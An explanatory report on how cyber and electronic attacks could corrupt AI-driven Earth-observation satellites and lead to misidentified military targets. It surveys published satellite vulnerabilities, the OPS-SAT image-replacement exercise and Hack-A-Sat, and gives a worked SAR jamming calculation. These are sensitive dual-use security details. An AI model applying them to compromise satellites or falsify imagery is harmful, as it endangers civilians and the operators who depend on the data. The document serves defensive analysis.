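# Cyber and electronic attacks on AI-driven satellites and the risk of misidentified targets

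## What is an AI-driven satellite, and what is feared if one is attacked?

An AI-driven satellite is a satellite whose sensing, data analysis or manoeuvring depends on machine learning, which is software that has learned a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. This software may run on the satellite or in a data centre on the ground. The satellites discussed here observe the Earth with cameras or with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image from many radar echoes collected as the satellite moves, and which works at night and through cloud. Insurers, commodity traders, environmental agencies and armed forces buy the data. Armed forces use it to find ships, aircraft and buildings, and in some cases to choose what to attack.

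In January 2025, a working group of the International Institute of Space Law (IISL), an association of space lawyers, wrote that cyber or electronic attacks on the essential components of an AI-driven satellite could lead to deaths. Such attacks could interfere with the satellite's decision-making and with "target identification", which means deciding what an observed object is and whether it is a military objective. As an example, the group wrote that a hacked AI-driven satellite "could cause indiscriminate damage". (In the law of war, an indiscriminate attack is one that is not directed at a specific military objective, or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires.) The group concluded that satellites need robust cybersecurity and that a human operator should oversee every use of them for targeting. The passage does not cite an incident, describe a mechanism or estimate the likelihood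 of such harm.

It also conflates a weapon in orbit that picks and attacks its own targets with a satellite that only observes. The working group wrote, for instance, that a satellite designed for military surveillance must not engage in indiscriminate attacks, but a camera in orbit can't attack anybody. Its mistakes can do harm only through a person or a weapon somewhere else. As far as the public record shows, satellites that would fire on something below them are still at the prototype stage. The United States has awarded at least one contract for prototype space-based interceptors under its Golden Dome missile defence initiative, according to Samson and Brett in *The Counterspace Surge* (2026), and these would aim at missiles in flight. So for now, the fear for civilians on the ground is mostly about satellites that observe and the people who trust them.

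### From the sensor to the commander

Engineers divide a space system into three segments. *A Lexicon for Outer Space Security*, a glossary from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), defines each one. The space segment is the satellite. The ground segment is the control centres, antennas and data centres on Earth. The link segment is the radio connections between the two.

Suppose a headquarters wants to know what is on an airfield. Someone enters a request, and the ground segment turns it into commands, which an antenna transmits to the satellite over the uplink. When the satellite next passes over the airfield, it points its sensor and records raw data. It stores the data until it is within reach of a ground station, or of another satellite that can relay them, and then sends them over the downlink. A data centre corrects the distortions and matches each pixel to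 a place on the map, a step called geo-rectification. Then software, an analyst or both label what the image contains. The result goes to an intelligence staff, who compare it with their other information, and some version of it reaches the commander.

This is still the normal process. In ScienceAlert's *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing* (2026), a manager at the satellite company Loft Orbital describes a user tasking the satellite, waiting for the image to arrive, and running a trained algorithm on it on the ground. The process is slow, often taking hours, and involves many computers, each of which an attacker might try to reach. But because the image itself reaches the ground, an analyst who doubts how a target has been labeled can open the image and check.

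### What machine learning does along the way

The oldest use of machine learning on satellites is discarding images, such as photographs of cloud, that would waste scarce downlink time. *Resuming Vision-Language Inference across Onboard Interruptions* (2026) gives two early examples of filtering on board: Phi-Sat-1, which discarded cloudy images, and Kodan, which selects the most valuable samples. This filtering is mostly harmless, but if a filter wrongly classes a clear image as cloudy, nobody on the ground receives the picture that would show the mistake.

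Object detection is a newer job for computers on board satellites. Planet Labs, an American company, operates the largest fleet of Earth-imaging satellites. On 25 March 2026, its Pelican-4 satellite photographed an airport from 500 kilometres above Alice Springs, Australia, then ran a detection model on the image using a small on-board NVIDIA Jetson Orin computer. The model found aircraft "in moments", according to Planet Labs' *Planet Successfully Runs AI in Space* (2026). Planet eventually wants to run the whole sequence in orbit, from capture through detection to geo-rectification, so that customers get a finished map layer within minutes.

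Planet put the model's "detection accuracy" at 80% on raw imagery, which could mean different things. Suppose the airport held 40 aircraft. If the model found 32 of them and reported nothing else, it missed a fifth of the aircraft (a recall of 80%). If it found all 40 but also reported ten sheds and fuel trucks as aircraft, a fifth of its reports were false positives (a precision of 80%). Planet says it is working on both precision and recall, but doesn't say which of them the figure describes, or whether it is some mixture. The difference may not matter much to a farmer or an insurer, but it matters a lot to someone compiling a list of things to bomb, because a false positive adds a shed to the list while a miss leaves an aircraft off it.

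The demonstration was also a first attempt on one image, and nobody was trying to deceive the model. Identifying an object as an aircraft doesn't establish that it is a military objective. An airliner and a military transport are both aircraft, and a detector of this sort doesn't produce the information needed to decide which of them an armed force may lawfully attack.

Some satellites now carry a more general kind of model, the vision-language model, which takes an image and a written instruction and returns text. It cuts the image into patches, converts each patch into numbers that a language model can process alongside words, and generates an answer one piece at a time. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Loft Orbital put such a model, Google DeepMind's Gemma 3, on the satellite YAM-9 as part of a system they call NAVI-Orbital. ScienceAlert reports that in ground tests the system sorted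 7,960 images into categories such as beach, residential area and mountain with 88.2% accuracy, getting roughly 940 wrong. The team had made only two live captures in orbit when it published.

NAVI-Orbital probably changes how people give a satellite its orders more than it changes accuracy. Teaching a satellite to recognise something new used to require writing command sequences, revalidating the onboard software and uploading new programs. Now, the researchers wrote, "re-targeting amounts to editing and uploading a new prompt", and people without specialist training can do it. This makes the operator's work easier, but it may also help an intruder. The researchers did not test hostile prompts, and they asked readers to treat their work as a demonstration of feasibility, not robustness.

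Hardware is unlikely to hold this back for long. The satellite Starcloud-1 carries an NVIDIA H100, a processor built for data centres. In March 2026, the chip company Syntiant and the satellite company Novi Space announced a test in orbit of AI that runs on very little power (SatNews, *Syntiant and Novi Space Successfully Demonstrate Low-Power AI Inference in Orbit*, 2026).

Software can also choose what a satellite observes next. SatNews reports that the Irish company Ubotica has demonstrated autonomous scheduling on board a satellite for maritime surveillance. A scheduling error differs from a detection error because the satellite may observe the wrong patch of sea even if the software correctly describes everything in the images.

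AI can also help steer satellites. *Space AI* (Wang, 2025), a survey of the field, notes that large constellations such as Starlink, SpaceX's network of internet satellites, rely increasingly on automated systems to predict close approaches and avoid collisions, although much of this automation is ordinary orbital calculation rather than machine learning. The defence company Shield AI and its partner Sedaro went further in August 2026 by testing an AI "pilot" on a satellite in low orbit, according to SatNews' *Shield AI and Sedaro Validate On-Orbit AI Pilot and Edge Autonomy* (2026). If this part of the system were attacked, an operator could lose the satellite and perhaps its neighbours, but the attack would not by itself cause a target to be misidentified, such as a school being labelled a barracks.

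### Who recognises targets in orbit, and who does it on the ground

The word "target" causes some confusion in this field because satellite operators usually use it to mean a place to photograph, while artillery officers use it to mean something to hit. A company that advertises "re-targeting" in orbit generally means photography. The programmes below differ in how close they come to the second meaning.

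Planet's Pelicans are the most visible example of dual-use satellites, which both civilians and armed forces rely on. Each one carries a Jetson computer, and after a launch on 3 May 2026 there were nine in orbit out of a planned 32, according to The Next Web's *Planet Labs is not selling satellite images* (2026). Planet's customers include NATO, two American intelligence agencies and the German government, which has a €240 million contract for dedicated Pelican capacity and related services. One of the American agencies pays for AI-assisted monitoring of shipping in the Asia-Pacific. The Swedish Air Force's first surveillance satellite also came from Planet and was launched from the same base on the same day, as Fiorenza (2026) reports in *Farnborough 2026*. Planet describes its onboard models as being in their early stages, and these contracts do not show that any customer already acts on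 labels made in orbit.

Novi Space first built its onboard computer for national security users, then planned a satellite constellation that would also serve commercial customers. The satellites would carry optical cameras, hyperspectral cameras (which split light into dozens or hundreds of narrow bands) and sensors for radio signals. Operators load trained models onto a satellite to process sensor data on board. The company's Bartholomeusz gave the reason in Breaking Defense's *Building on DoD demos, NOVI plans dual use imagery constellation* (2025): "in military applications, time matters, latency matters".

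A more explicitly military project is a constellation from Loft Orbital and the German defence company Helsing, which would detect and classify objects in orbit for purposes that include tracking troop movements. Entrepreneur Loop's *Loft Orbital’s AI Powered Satellites Launch Is Set to Redefine Defense Intelligence* reads like marketing, so it is better evidence of what the companies want to sell than of what works. AI processing of radar data in orbit is further behind. The Japanese operator Synspective still only aims to demonstrate it for SAR, on partners' satellites, according to Aviation Week's *Synspective Plans SAR Data Crunching On Orbital Compute Satellites*. Civil researchers have shown that putting new analysis software on other people's satellites is practical. Zilberstein, Candela and colleagues (2025) list two commercial spacecraft, CogniSAT-6 and ION SCV-004, that have already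 run software from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

The large military programmes that have said where they recognise targets do it on the ground. The US Space Force, for example, is developing the Space-Based Airborne Moving Target Indicator to track aircraft from orbit. Space Systems Command's *Securing the Ultimate High Ground* describes a system that combines sensors in space, secure links, and ground processing in which AI filters out clutter and picks out targets. This is full military target recognition and it depends completely on satellites, but someone who wanted to corrupt the recognition itself would attack the computers on the ground.

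China's Air Target Agent System seems to belong in the same group. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences unveiled it in April 2026 as a tool for analysing satellite imagery. Kong (2026) reports in *China touts AI ‘brain’ to speed up satellite targeting* that its language models break a task into steps, select algorithms for them and recover from failures without human help. Kong also mentions reports that the United States is using large AI models at every stage of targeting in the Iran war, from satellite imagery to the final choice of strikes, though how those systems work remains classified.

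Public sources can't establish what classified satellites do, so this account may be out of date. In those sources, image recognition in orbit is limited to demonstrations and young dual-use fleets, and most of the work that feeds military decisions happens on the ground. More of that work seems set to move into orbit, because the commercial case is strong. Results arrive in minutes instead of hours, and the satellite transmits far less data. Loft Orbital's manager told ScienceAlert that a satellite could watch a coastline or a border and report back only when something met the user's criteria. As noted earlier, if a satellite sends down a label and coordinates instead of a picture, the analyst has nothing to compare the label with. Operators could send a cropped image with each report, and sensible ones presumably will, but the crops wouldn't show anything the model failed to report.

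### The ways to attack a satellite

A counterspace weapon is anything used to disrupt, deceive, damage or destroy a space system, including its ground stations and radio links. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report*, an annual survey of what 13 countries are developing, sorts these weapons into five classes. Direct-ascent weapons are missiles fired from Earth; China destroyed one of its own weather satellites this way in 2007. Co-orbital weapons are satellites that manoeuvre close to another satellite to ram it, grab it or explode beside it. Directed-energy weapons are lasers and high-powered microwaves, which can dazzle a camera or burn out electronics. The other two classes are electronic warfare and cyber.

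Other surveys classify counterspace weapons differently. CSIS's *Counterspace Weapons 101* (2019), a primer from a Washington research institute, uses four categories, one of which covers an ordinary rocket fired at a ground station. The ground segment is therefore also part of the target.

Electronic warfare is the most widely held of the five. Victoria Samson, who co-edits the Secure World Foundation's survey, said at a panel transcribed in CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026) that nearly every country surveyed has some such capability, while far fewer have the more escalatory kinds. The foundation also finds that only non-destructive means are being used in active conflicts.

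Electronic and cyber attacks are more relevant to the problem of misidentified targets than missiles and lasers, because corrupting an identification means getting the system to deliver something plausible but false. If a missile destroys a satellite or a laser dazzles it, the people waiting for the picture can tell that they don't have it. A commander might then strike on the basis of old information and kill civilians, but that isn't the harm the working group described.

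Unlike a cyber attack, an electronic attack uses radio signals and does not require breaking into a computer. Jamming drowns a wanted signal in noise, while spoofing sends a false signal that a receiver accepts as real. According to UNIDIR's *Electronic / Electromagnetic Counterspace Capabilities*, a hostile party can use spoofing to insert false data or false commands. Samson and Brett report that Iran spoofed Starlink terminals during protests in January 2026 and briefly cut its population off from the internet.

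A cyberattack targets software, data or networks. In August 2022 the Finnish radar satellite company ICEYE signed a contract to supply Ukraine with SAR imagery. A group calling itself the Cyber Army of Russia urged its followers to crash ICEYE's servers by flooding them with traffic, but the address it published belonged to a European Space Agency web portal. Samson and Brett could not tell whether the group had misunderstood the connection between the two organisations or had meant to attack the agency.

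The two kinds of attack overlap. Someone who spoofs the command uplink uses only radio but may gain control of the satellite, much as a hacker would. CSIS also distinguishes attacks by how easily the operator can detect them, which matters more here. The operator will probably notice if someone seizes control of a satellite, but may not notice at the time if an intruder alters the data to show false information.

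### Four conditions

For an attack on an observation satellite to end in the damage the working group feared, four things have to happen:

1. An attacker gains access to some part of the system, or influences it from outside.
2. The output becomes wrong in a way that bears on a target.
3. Nobody notices in time.
4. Someone uses force because of the wrong output.

Access here includes ways of influencing the system without breaking into the satellite. An attacker could paint a pattern on a roof to mislead a detector, or tamper with a model's training images years before launch. Access alone may not be enough to produce wrong output. An intruder who can send one command can perhaps switch a camera off, but making the system report a missile launcher at a chosen street corner probably requires knowledge of the model, the image format and the mapping step, and the result has to look ordinary.

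Whether anyone notices depends heavily on where the recognition happens and what data the satellite sends to the ground. The use of force depends on people and procedures that have little to do with space: how many independent sources a headquarters requires before it strikes, how long it allows for checking, and how much its staff trust the software.

Since all four conditions have to hold, their probabilities multiply. If each had an even chance once the earlier ones had occurred, the whole sequence would have one chance in sixteen. (These numbers are only illustrative; the working group gives none.) The feared outcome is therefore less likely than any single step, and a defence at any one point can prevent it. But the conditions aren't independent. A capable attacker will pick the error that is hardest to notice and most likely to provoke a strike, so success at the start can make the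 later steps more likely.

The other three also don't require an attacker. A model that is right 80% of the time still makes errors, and some may go unnoticed and lead to the use of force. Largely the same checks would have to catch both these errors and planted ones. But while ordinary errors occur where the model performs poorly, an attacker chooses where to plant one, and could well choose the place where the checks are weakest.

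## How can an intruder reach a satellite's computers and data?

An intruder might come in through the operator's office network, a ground station, the command link, a supplier's software or an application hosted on the satellite. Depending on the route, the intruder may be able to read or withhold data, change images or the model that analyses them, or command the satellite.

Reading a satellite's data harms nobody directly, but an intruder can learn from it what a normal image or report looks like. Withholding images or pointing the camera elsewhere mostly just deprives someone of a picture. An intruder who can change the images or the model, however, can plant a false target. A team that takes over a whole spacecraft may therefore show less about the risk of false targets than a team that quietly swaps one image.

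### The office and the control room

An intruder's easiest way in is probably the operator's office network, where staff read email and open attachments. This route dates back to at least 1987, when a group of West German computer enthusiasts got into 135 computers on a NASA research network and browsed for at least three months, according to Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Space systems as targets and tools for cyberattacks* (2026). That network carried nothing classified. In a satellite company's office today, an intruder might find passwords, manuals and customers' orders, and a military customer's orders would show which places it is watching. Stealing this information would not alter any images, but it would give the intruder a foothold for further attacks.

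An intruder can reach a satellite through the mission-control software that operators use to send commands and read the satellite's status. In two open-source packages, Yamcs and OpenC3 COSMOS, operators do this through a web page. In *Burning, Trashing, Spacecraft Crashing*, Olchawa, Starcik and colleagues (2025) demonstrated attacks on both that begin with a phishing message to an operator. A flaw in the web page then lets the attacker's script run with the operator's permissions. In Yamcs the script could make requests in the operator's name, and in OpenC3 COSMOS it could run the attacker's programs. The security news site Red Hot Cyber reports that the team worked in a simulator, and that a command to fire the engines did not immediately appear on the operator's display.

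Olchawa and colleagues list 34 published flaws in seven packages, nine of them rated critical:

| Software | Purpose | Flaws listed | Rated critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamcs 5.8.6 | Mission control | 8 | 1 |
| OpenC3 COSMOS 6.0.0 | Mission control | 7 | 4 |
| NASA AIT-Core 2.5.2 | Operating instruments and small satellites | 6 | 1 |
| NASA cFS (Aquila) | Flight software | 4 | 1 |
| NASA Open MCT 3.1.0 | Mission-control displays | 3 | 0 |
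| NASA F Prime 3.4.3 | Flight software | 3 | 2 |
| NASA CryptoLib 1.3.0 | Protecting commands and telemetry | 3 | 0 |

Severity ratings need careful reading because they reflect how hard a flaw is to exploit as well as what it can do. Another CryptoLib flaw, titled "Spacecraft Hijacking", is rated low.

The images are also kept outside the control software. In Olchawa and colleagues' diagram of an example mission, a separate data centre and a user portal sit beside the control centre, while the demonstrations attacked the control software and the spacecraft. An intruder in the data centre could alter an image before the model processes it, replace the model, or edit the label in the finished report. Since most military image analysis still happens on the ground, this looks like the most direct route to a false target, and it would be much like an intrusion into any other data centre.

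### Ground stations and unencrypted links

An intruder in a ground station can copy or withhold data, and can also alter them unless the satellite attaches a cryptographic signature. An eavesdropper can often read the data without breaking in anywhere.

*Don't Look Up* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) showed that an intruder can intercept satellite data with inexpensive equipment. The researchers set up a consumer satellite dish on a university roof in San Diego, with about $600 worth of equipment, and pointed it at geostationary satellites, which stay above a fixed point on the equator. Between August 2024 and February 2025, they recorded traffic from 411 transponders (the relays that send signals back to Earth) on 39 satellites. Half of the links carried unencrypted internet traffic.

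Some of the intercepted traffic was military. Links belonging to the Mexican government and armed forces exposed the locations, deployments and mission roles of aircraft, ships and armoured vehicles, along with live position data. The team also picked up encrypted and unencrypted traffic from US military-owned ships, which was enough to work out the ships' names.

A few owners had security measures that failed to protect the satellite link. T-Mobile's link used a security protocol with the encryption set to none. KPU, an Alaskan telephone company, discovered that its encrypted tunnel ended at the satellite modem, so its data crossed the satellite link unencrypted. Zhang, Dai and colleagues report in *Eavesdropping on Internal Networks via Unencrypted Satellites* that new scans confirmed repairs at T-Mobile, Walmart and KPU. In October 2025 they were still withholding details of some other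 affected systems while they contacted the owners.

The survey is indirect evidence about target identification. The team only listened, could hear just one direction of each exchange, and studied satellites that relay communications. It did not study low orbits, where many observation satellites fly. CSIS's *The Satellite Encryption Gap* points out that any space system that transmits without encryption has the same weakness, whatever its orbit, but this doesn't show how many observation satellites transmit that way.

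The survey is relevant to the last stage of transmission, from the data centre to a remote headquarters. The Mexican links seemed to connect command centres, surveillance outposts and mobile units. Someone reading the traffic on such a link would learn which vehicles the headquarters staff already know about, and so which false report they would find believable.

### The command link

To command a satellite from their own antenna, attackers need a transmitter, the right frequency and message format, and any secret the satellite requires, though some satellites require none. A working ground station can now cost less than $10,000, although engineers long assumed that the cost would keep attackers out.

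Johannes Willbold and colleagues examined the firmware, or built-in software, of three satellites in *Space Odyssey* (2023), a study presented in Ruhr University Bochum's *Satellite security lags decades behind the state of the art*. To obtain the firmware, they had to spend a long time persuading the owners and sign contracts with them. They found 13 vulnerabilities, spread across all three satellites.

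The simplest case was ESTCube-1, an Estonian student satellite that retired in 2015. It accepted commands from anyone who knew the format, and two of those commands let the sender read or overwrite any part of its memory. Researchers rebuilt the satellite's computer in a laboratory, sent it a message over the same interface, and made it play sound through a loudspeaker, which showed that it was running their code.

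OPS-SAT, a small European Space Agency satellite, had two radios for commands. The software for one of them included encryption and authentication, but the developers had switched both off when they built it. On Flying Laptop, a larger satellite that the University of Stuttgart built with Airbus, the operators encrypted commands but didn't authenticate them. Encryption hides a command's contents, but without authentication the satellite can't verify who sent it. An attacker may therefore be able to record a genuine command and resend it later without being able to read it.

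None of these attacks was tried on a satellite in orbit. The team tested OPS-SAT's software in an emulator and checked Flying Laptop's only by reading the code. To find out how typical the three satellites were, they surveyed 19 professionals, who described 17 satellites. Nine of these had some measure to keep strangers from taking control, three had none, and for the other five the respondents didn't know or wouldn't say. Five of the nine relied at least partly on keeping the message format secret. The sample was small and entirely European, but a later American study had similar results. For *Unencrypted Flying Objects*, McAmis, Haas and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight members of four university satellite clubs and audited three clubs' code. In every project, they found flaws that an attacker on the ground could exploit.

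According to Ruhr University Bochum, an attacker with this access to the weaker satellites could cut off the ground controllers and take pictures, although Thorsten Holz, who co-wrote the study, cautions that steering a satellite isn't easy. The bus, which flies the satellite, controls the payload, which includes the camera and any computer that analyses its images. An attacker who controls the bus can therefore probably reach the images and the model, but would still have to write software that produces convincing false pictures on someone else's hardware.

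Wrecking a satellite takes much less skill. According to Kaspersky ICS CERT, in 1988 an operator left one hyphen out of a command to the Soviet Mars probe Phobos 1 and skipped the usual computer check because the checking computer was out of order. The command switched off the thrusters that kept the probe facing the Sun, so its batteries ran down and the mission ended. An attacker could do the same on purpose, but this would not produce a false target.

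### Software from suppliers

Satellite builders buy or download much of their software, so the same mistake can end up on many spacecraft. Willbold's team found such a mistake in a free file-storage library whose code had last changed in 2014. The library came with a satellite computer that more than 75 missions had used. But the danger to each satellite depends on how it uses the library. On OPS-SAT, an attacker could have reached the faulty function only through a debugging port, which is no use in orbit.

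Even CryptoLib, from the table above, had a serious flaw, although its whole purpose is security. In September 2025 the security company AISLE reported the flaw, which had been in the login code for three years. The code passed a username and a file path to the operating system without checking them, so a maliciously written username could run as a command. According to AISLE's *Command Injection in NASA CryptoLib (CVE-2025-59534)*, the maintainers proposed a repair within hours and had released it by the fourth day. An attacker would have needed prior access to the machine, and someone would have had to apply the malicious settings. If both conditions were met, the attacker could have stolen keys or interfered with the systems that exchange commands and data with a spacecraft.

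A corrected library protects a satellite only after someone installs it. ESTCube-1's team told Willbold's group that uploading new firmware usually took several days to a week because the radio was slow.

Suppliers can also pass on malicious code without knowing it. On 21 October 2026 someone published a version of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, that contained a program for stealing login credentials. AISLE states that its filter caught the package three minutes after release. Nothing links the case to satellites, but a company that builds its image analysis from public machine-learning packages is exposed in the same way. Such a package can give an intruder direct access to the computers that hold the images and the model, without using a radio.

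### Applications hosted on the satellite

OPS-SAT was an ESA satellite on which outside teams could run software that was too risky for other missions. This is why it was used for the test that has probably come closest to the danger of a falsified target.

In 2023, ESA and the security company CYSEC arranged for four researchers from the French defence company Thales to attack an ESA satellite. The researchers started with an experimenter's standard access rights. They uploaded software that looked harmless but contained a weakness, then exploited that weakness to reach a control layer normally closed to experimenters (ESA, 2023). From there they replaced an image from the satellite's camera and turned the satellite away from its normal orientation. Thales (2023) adds that the team could mask chosen areas in the images while hiding its activity from ESA.

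An intruder who replaces an image on board the satellite defeats the simplest check on a machine's label, which is to look at the picture. If the intruder changes the picture before it leaves the satellite, or before an onboard model processes it, the picture and the label will agree. The analyst would need a second source, such as an image from another company's satellite, to notice anything wrong.

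The exercise stopped well short of creating a false target. Neither account mentions a recognition model or an attempt to fool an analyst with the altered image. Masking an area is also easier than adding a false object to it, because a convincing fake vehicle needs the right size, shadow and surroundings. A mask makes a detector miss things, which could get soldiers killed if they relied on the detector, but it wouldn't by itself turn a civilian building into a target. Thales sells security to satellite operators, so it has a reason to describe the result as dramatically as the facts allow.

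*Didelot Maurice-Michel Hacked a Satellite* reports that Maurice-Michel, a security researcher who had seen an advertisement for CYSEC's contest, found other flaws in the satellite that Thales had breached. These flaws allowed a guest application to escape its enclosure and gain full rights over the payload computer. Willbold's team then noticed that the main computer handled commands from the payload computer the same way as commands from the protected radio. Together, these findings mean that a guest application could in principle have taken over the entire satellite.

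ESA closed the route Thales had used and fixed the flaws Maurice-Michel had reported. The OPS-SAT team acknowledged Willbold's findings but didn't tell his group what it had done about them.

ESA also offered the reassurance that none of its other satellites allowed outsiders to run software on board. Running other people's applications in orbit has since become a business, however, as with Novi Space's planned constellation. These companies may well isolate their customers' software better than OPS-SAT did. If one of them doesn't, a malicious customer could read, withhold or alter other customers' images, or tamper with a model on the same computer.

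### What an invited attack can prove

The other famous test in orbit was a competition, the US Space Force's Hack-A-Sat 4, held over two days in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Five teams, chosen from more than 700, attacked Moonlighter, a small satellite that the Aerospace Corporation and Space Systems Command had built for the purpose, according to Breaking Defense's *Italian team wins Space Force’s first on-orbit Hack-A-Sat contest* (2023). Two of the nine challenges involved ground systems and seven involved the satellite in orbit. In one, teams had to make Moonlighter photograph a place of their choice and send the picture to a ground station. In another, they had to get around a block that stopped it from photographing certain places, Breaking Defense reports. The Italian team mHACKeroni won the $50,000 first prize.

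These challenges concern what a satellite looks at. Without faking any pictures, an intruder who controlled this could take ones that the owner wanted nobody to have, or keep the camera pointed elsewhere while something happened.

Moonlighter can't show how often real satellites have such holes, because the organisers wanted contestants to have something to solve. An announcement from the Air Force Research Laboratory praised its "intentionally designed challenges", and Payload's *Moonlighter’s Second Act To Test Cyber Tech In Orbit* calls the satellite a "hacking sandbox". The contest does show that outsiders can learn to operate an unfamiliar satellite, over a real radio link with short passes overhead, well enough to make it do something specific.

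Because Thales had permission for the attack, its team had advance information about OPS-SAT's inner workings and could rehearse on an identical copy on the ground. A hostile intelligence service would have to steal that information or build its own copy, and it couldn't count on a second attempt if the first was detected. ESA also knew the attack was coming, so the exercise didn't test whether an unprepared operator would have noticed it.

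The evidence is also limited by which satellites researchers study. They choose small ones because universities will share the code and because large geostationary satellites are too complicated for a first study. University teams are short of money and security experience. In Willbold's survey, heavier satellites were more likely to use standard communication protocols, and military satellites probably authenticate their commands and keep the keys in protected hardware.

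Most of the mission software in these tests was also open for anyone to read. Finding a flaw in Yamcs takes skill and patience, but an attacker doesn't have to steal the code first. Getting a copy of a spy satellite's software might take years.

The tests on OPS-SAT and ESTCube-1 don't show that a stranger could take over a military reconnaissance satellite. The lack of published flaws in secret satellites is also weak evidence that they are secure, because hardly anyone outside has had the chance to look. Several of the students whom McAmis and colleagues interviewed saw security shortcomings in industry and government too, though these were only impressions. Much of the imagery that armed forces buy comes from commercial fleets, which have bigger budgets and more to lose than a student club but may also use off-the-shelf parts, rented antennas and other people's code. The published tests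 are probably more relevant to those fleets than to classified satellites.

### How far does AI lower the cost?

All of these routes require an attacker to spend time reading manuals, working out message formats and searching code for mistakes. AI reduces that time. Andrzej Olchawa, who led the mission-control demonstrations, told Space.com's Pultarova in *An AI cyberattack could trigger a satellite apocalypse* that interpreting a satellite's commands and status data once meant studying thousands of pages of technical material. Now, he said, a person with minimal expertise can have a language model write the necessary software.

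AI can also find these flaws. Human reviewers missed the CryptoLib mistake for three years because the dangerous step was visible only to someone who followed a username through several files. A researcher at AISLE chose CryptoLib, and the company's automated analyser then found the flaw without further help. AISLE was advertising its own product, but the maintainers accepted the report and changed the code. The company has since announced 16 flaws in the network analyser Wireshark and six serious ones in the video software FFmpeg, both in the late summer of 2026. There is no reason to think that attackers have worse tools.

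When maintainers fix a flaw in a public software library, the fix reveals where the flaw was. Clémence Poirier, a security researcher at ETH Zurich, told Pultarova that AI has greatly shortened the time it takes to exploit a known flaw. Satellites could be more exposed than most computers because they can take longer to update. A web server can often run the fixed version the same day, but a satellite with a slow radio may need a week, and an older one may never get it.

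Researchers at CR14, an Estonian centre that trains people to attack and defend space systems, told Pultarova that an AI-led attack could wreak havoc in orbit in as little as two years. That estimate is a judgement by people who run exercises, and the article gives no calculation behind it. In the same article, Poirier said that no known AI-enabled cyberattack on a space system had taken place so far. Her statement can't cover secret or later attacks, and a victim may never find out whether an intruder used a language model. As an example of preparation, she cited a 2024 disclosure by OpenAI and Microsoft that Fancy Bear, a Russian state hacking group, had used language models to research satellite communications and radar.

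Kristjan Keskküla, who heads CR14's space range, worries that hackers will hijack satellites and make them collide. They would need to control the bus of a satellite that can change its orbit. Unlike the misidentification of a target, this scenario wouldn't require anyone to believe something false.

AI helps an attacker least when a satellite's keys are well protected and its software is unpublished. A language model can explain a command format, but it can't supply a secret key or search code that the attacker doesn't have. AI is more useful against office staff. Martin Hanson of CR14 told Pultarova that phishing attacks in Europe had grown by 500% over the past few years, and he expects AI to make them more personal by imitating the victim's friends and coworkers. A well-protected satellite is probably easier to attack through the people who work with its images and the data centre where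 software labels them.

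## What do jamming and spoofing do to the information a satellite delivers?

An attacker with only a radio transmitter can block a satellite's information, degrade it, or falsify it so that it still looks valid. Only false information directly creates a target that isn't there, though a headquarters that loses its images may rely on outdated ones.

The downlink is the easiest thing to stop. A jammer near a ground station can drown out the signal while the satellite is sending its images. The satellite can often store the images and resend them through another station, so the jamming may only delay them by hours. Falsifying the downlink is harder if the satellite signs its data cryptographically.

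Digital signatures can't protect a synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sensor from spoofing, because natural radar echoes carry no signature and the sensor records whatever arrives from the ground at the right frequency. An optical camera records light, so a radio attack can affect its output only through the satellite's links or its navigation receiver.

### How SAR forms an image

A SAR satellite sends out thousands of microwave pulses a second and records the echoes. An echo's delay gives the distance to whatever reflected it. The smallest difference in distance the radar can separate is c/(2B), where c is the speed of light and B is the pulse's bandwidth, the range of frequencies it covers. A bandwidth of 100 megahertz gives a smallest separation of 1.5 metres.

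Detail along the direction of flight is harder to get. An ordinary radar 700 kilometres away would need an antenna several kilometres long to separate objects five metres apart. SAR imitates such an antenna by using the satellite's motion and what *Rydberg Receivers for Space Applications* (2026) calls the "coherent summation of successive pulses". A computer works out how the distance to each point on the ground changed as the satellite flew past, uses this to line up the echoes' wave crests, and adds them. Echoes from a real object reinforce each other, while random noise doesn't line up and so grows much more slowly.

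### Why a small transmitter can drown out a large radar

The radar's signal spreads out on the way down and again on the way back, so the echo fades with the fourth power of the distance. A jammer's signal travels only one way, so it fades with the square. If the distance doubles, the echo drops to a sixteenth of its strength while the jamming drops to a quarter.

RF Cafe's *Electronic Warfare and Radar Systems Engineering Handbook*, an online copy of a US Navy reference work, derives the ratio of the two at the radar's receiver:

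J/S = 4πR² · Pj · Gj / (Pt · Gt · σ)

J is the received jamming power and S is the power of the echo. The table describes an invented radar satellite observing a truck with a jammer parked beside it.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| R | Distance from the satellite to the truck and jammer | 700 km |
| Pj | Power of the jammer's transmitter | 100 W |
| Gj | Gain of the jammer's antenna (how strongly it focuses power towards the satellite) | 1,000 |
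| Pt | Power of the radar's transmitter during a pulse | 5,000 W |
| Gt | Gain of the radar's antenna | 30,000 |
| σ | Radar cross-section of the truck (how large it appears to the radar) | 100 m² |

The truck can be treated as a transmitter because it reflects a little of the radar's power. Its effective power is Pt·Gt·σ/(4πR²), or about 0.0024 watts. The jammer's effective power, which is its transmitter power times its antenna gain, is 100,000 watts. The ratio of the jammer's power to the truck's, J/S, is therefore about 41 million.

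That ratio applies before the computer adds up the echoes. According to AGI's *SAR Constants and Equations*, the processing multiplies the strength of the true echo by three factors: the time the radar observes a point, the number of pulses per second, and the pulse compression ratio, which is a pulse's length times its bandwidth. If the radar observes the truck for half a second, sends 2,000 pulses a second, and uses 50-microsecond pulses with a bandwidth of 100 megahertz, the gain is 0.5 × 2,000 × 5,000, or 5 million. Dividing 41 million by 5 million leaves the jamming about eight times stronger than the truck's echo. Engineers do this calculation in decibels, a logarithmic scale that turns division into subtraction, so they would write 76 − 67 = 9 dB.

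A 100-watt jammer could hide a truck from a 5,000-watt radar, but the return from a ship with a hundred times the truck's radar cross-section would still be about 12 times stronger than the noise. The example assumes that the jammer is in the radar's main beam and puts all its power into the radar's frequencies. If the operator doesn't know those frequencies, the jammer has to spread its power over a wider band. According to the handbook, the ratio a jammer needs depends on the technique and the radar, and some radars reject very strong jamming or switch to a special mode.

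An aircraft can fly closer until the target's radar echo "burns through" the jamming, but a satellite must stay in its orbit. Condley (1991) argued in *Some system considerations for electronic countermeasures to synthetic aperture radar* that jamming would tend to nullify the usefulness of space radar for watching ships, which the SEASAT satellite had shown in 1978.

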